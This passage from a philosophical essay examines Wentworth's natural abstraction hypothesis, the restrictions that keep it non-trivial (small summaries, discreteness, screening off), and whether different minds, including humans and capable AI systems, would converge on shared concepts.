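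A similar problem arises in theories of explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's criteria favour explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost empty. One of her examples is a pigeon trained to peck at red targets. "It pecks when it sees a red target, is tickled or receives some other stimulus" covers more cases than "it pecks when it sees a red target", so a criterion that rewards coverage seems to favour ever longer lists of causes.

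Woodward answers that an experimenter can change the target's colour without tickling the pigeon, and can use a blindfold to block the effect of colour but not the effect of tickling. Colour and tickling are therefore separate variables, and we lose information by merging them. The answer is good because it relies on a physical fact about the causes. The nested reply also needs physical restrictions, and its defenders can offer three.

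The simplest requirement is that a summary must be small. In his slides, Wentworth adds that small summaries must be fairly common for science to work. This size requirement excludes the list of molecules that we need during a gas's first nanosecond, but it doesn't require a summary to fit in a human mind. One of Wentworth's examples is the DNA sequence shared by a species of tree. Once we know it, we learn little more about one tree from another, and we can work it out from a moderate sample of trees. Nobody can memorise the whole sequence, but people could infer that something made the trees alike long before anyone could read DNA. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, though, much of its sequence would no longer help predict anything far away, and so would not be a natural abstraction.

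We should therefore compare the size of a summary with the size of the system's full state. For a gas, the drop in size after the first few collisions is enormous by any standard. The summary of a rock's gravity grows steadily as we approach the rock, so any cut-off between small and large is arbitrary.

Wentworth relies more on a second restriction, that natural abstractions form a nearly discrete set. He grants that people on an island near the equator might have no concept of snow. But he doesn't expect two people who have the concept to differ by arbitrarily small amounts in what they mean by it. If some people distinguish many kinds of snow, he expects each kind to be equally unambiguous. The hypothesis would then rule out a lot, because it predicts that capable agents won't use a continuum of slightly different concepts. Wentworth also accepts that the hypothesis would be false if agents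 with different goals and constraints failed to converge.

His evidence is that people learn what others mean by a word from relatively few examples. Suppose a new word could apply to any group of objects from a set of 20. There are about a million possible groups, and someone who learned whether the word applies to 19 of the objects still couldn't infer whether it applies to the twentieth. Since people can learn words from a few examples, they must be choosing among far fewer meanings. This is good evidence that people share a limited set of concepts, but weaker evidence that the environment supplies the set, because people also have similar brains and senses. The case for the environment would be more convincing if very different minds could learn each other's words as easily.

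The set may also be more discrete at some scales than at others. Wimsatt conjectured that regular, predictable behaviour is concentrated at certain sizes, with a sharp peak for single atoms and lower, broader peaks for larger things. If he is right, concepts should be more clearly separated in chemistry than in ecology. Turbulence is a difficult case at any size because it has no preferred averaging width.

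One possible solution is to treat averaged wind as a single concept with an adjustable width. A reader of *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly argued that cultures have measured in metres, yards and cubits, but the natural abstraction is distance. Agents could share the concept of averaged wind and still need to tell each other which width they used. Vague edges are less of a problem. Ladyman notes that the number of tectonic plates depends on how geologists define them, but everybody agrees about the major ones.

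The third restriction is that not every boundary or grouping qualifies. Wentworth requires an object's boundary to be locally minimal. Franklin and Robertson propose another test, for which non-fundamental things a scientific realist should accept. Its first part, *screening off*, resembles Woodward's conditional irrelevance. For example, the motion of water molecules affects whether a kettle boils, but once we know the temperature, further details of their motion make almost no difference. Total cholesterol fails this condition as a cause of heart disease because the type of cholesterol also matters.

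Like Robertson's average position of everyone in Cambridge, the average position of someone's lost socks fails because we can't predict it without tracking each sock. The same goes for a "trout-turkey", a philosopher's invented object made of one trout and one turkey. Franklin and Robertson don't try to explain why "trout" is a better variable than "trout-turkey" in the first place, so they leave part of Soto's problem unsolved.

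The second part of their test, *novelty*, requires a thing to take part in relationships of a different type from those among its parts. A pair of orbiting stars passes the screening-off part, because its centre of mass is enough to predict its path around a distant black hole. It fails novelty because the pair obeys the same law of gravity as each star. An astronomer would still use the centre of mass as a summary, so screening off is the more useful part of the test for natural abstractions. Novelty concerns whether we should count the pair as an additional thing.

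Franklin and Robertson also avoid the term "scale relative", because their levels don't always correspond to particular scales. *Autonomy generalised* allows for partial autonomy, in which screening off is incomplete, so some lower-level details still matter and others don't. The wind-farm engineer's averages are partially autonomous.

These restrictions keep the hypothesis from being trivial, since they exclude lost socks, tenth digits and arbitrary sets of wavelengths. But they are additions to the nested reply, which by itself allows a neighbourhood of any size. Whether a system satisfies them is an empirical question. A gas does after its first nanosecond, but turbulence does only in part.

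### A shared stock and a shared choice

Even if the world supplies a discrete set of abstractions, different minds may use different parts of it. Wentworth's answer depends on general intelligence. He argues that some agents don't learn their immediate goals until late, like players of a game who find out how to win only near the end. Until then, they benefit from gathering resources and information and building tools useful for many goals. Such agents have reason to learn many abstractions and to be able to pick up new ones.

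Wentworth believes that humans can pick up essentially any natural abstraction they need. Even if an AI developed a goal about "molecular squiggles", he expects that he could probably understand the concept once he paid attention to it. He also expects a highly capable AI to already track the most broadly relevant abstractions, including most general properties of humans.

Wentworth supports this with an argument about computation, in a reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*. An agent could simulate the world in full detail, which would be accurate but take an enormous amount of computation. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, but would then make mistakes. Wentworth argues that an agent has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. This is plausible for systems with small summaries, though it doesn't imply that every agent will use the same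 abstractions.

The argument could also become circular. Wentworth says that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If this is part of what "general intelligence" means, then general intelligences can learn those abstractions by definition. To test the claim, we would need to measure generality another way, such as by success at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and then check whether agents that score well can learn one another's concepts.

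The essay's author doubts that a concept is natural just because people can learn it. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers. Researchers who wanted to understand bees learned what the dance means, but only after years of study. The author sees this as a deliberate effort to understand another creature and thinks we shouldn't call it natural convergence.

Observers who share an environment can have a reason to make that effort. One reader suggested putting both players of the essay's pixel game on the same board. Learning about rims would then help the player who thinks in halves to predict which pixels her opponent will change. Wentworth agreed with a similar point, that an unnatural abstraction can become natural if enough influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict distant events. For example, a border drawn arbitrarily on a map can later help to predict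 languages, prices and roads. Such an abstraction exists because of observers, but it is then a fact about the world for everyone else.

None of this guarantees that different minds will choose the same concepts. Suppose there are 1,000 natural abstractions and each of two minds regularly uses 50. If they choose at random, they will share only two or three on average. They could still learn each other's concepts fairly easily, since ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among 1,000. That would be enough for translation, but it would not support Wentworth's original claim that a wide variety of minds use roughly the same concepts.

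That requires some abstractions to be much more useful than others for nearly every goal. If both minds needed the same 40 and chose only the other ten freely, they would share at least 40 of their 50. Wentworth's expectation about the most broadly relevant abstractions amounts to claiming that our world is more like this second case, but the ability to learn any concept on demand is equally compatible with the first.
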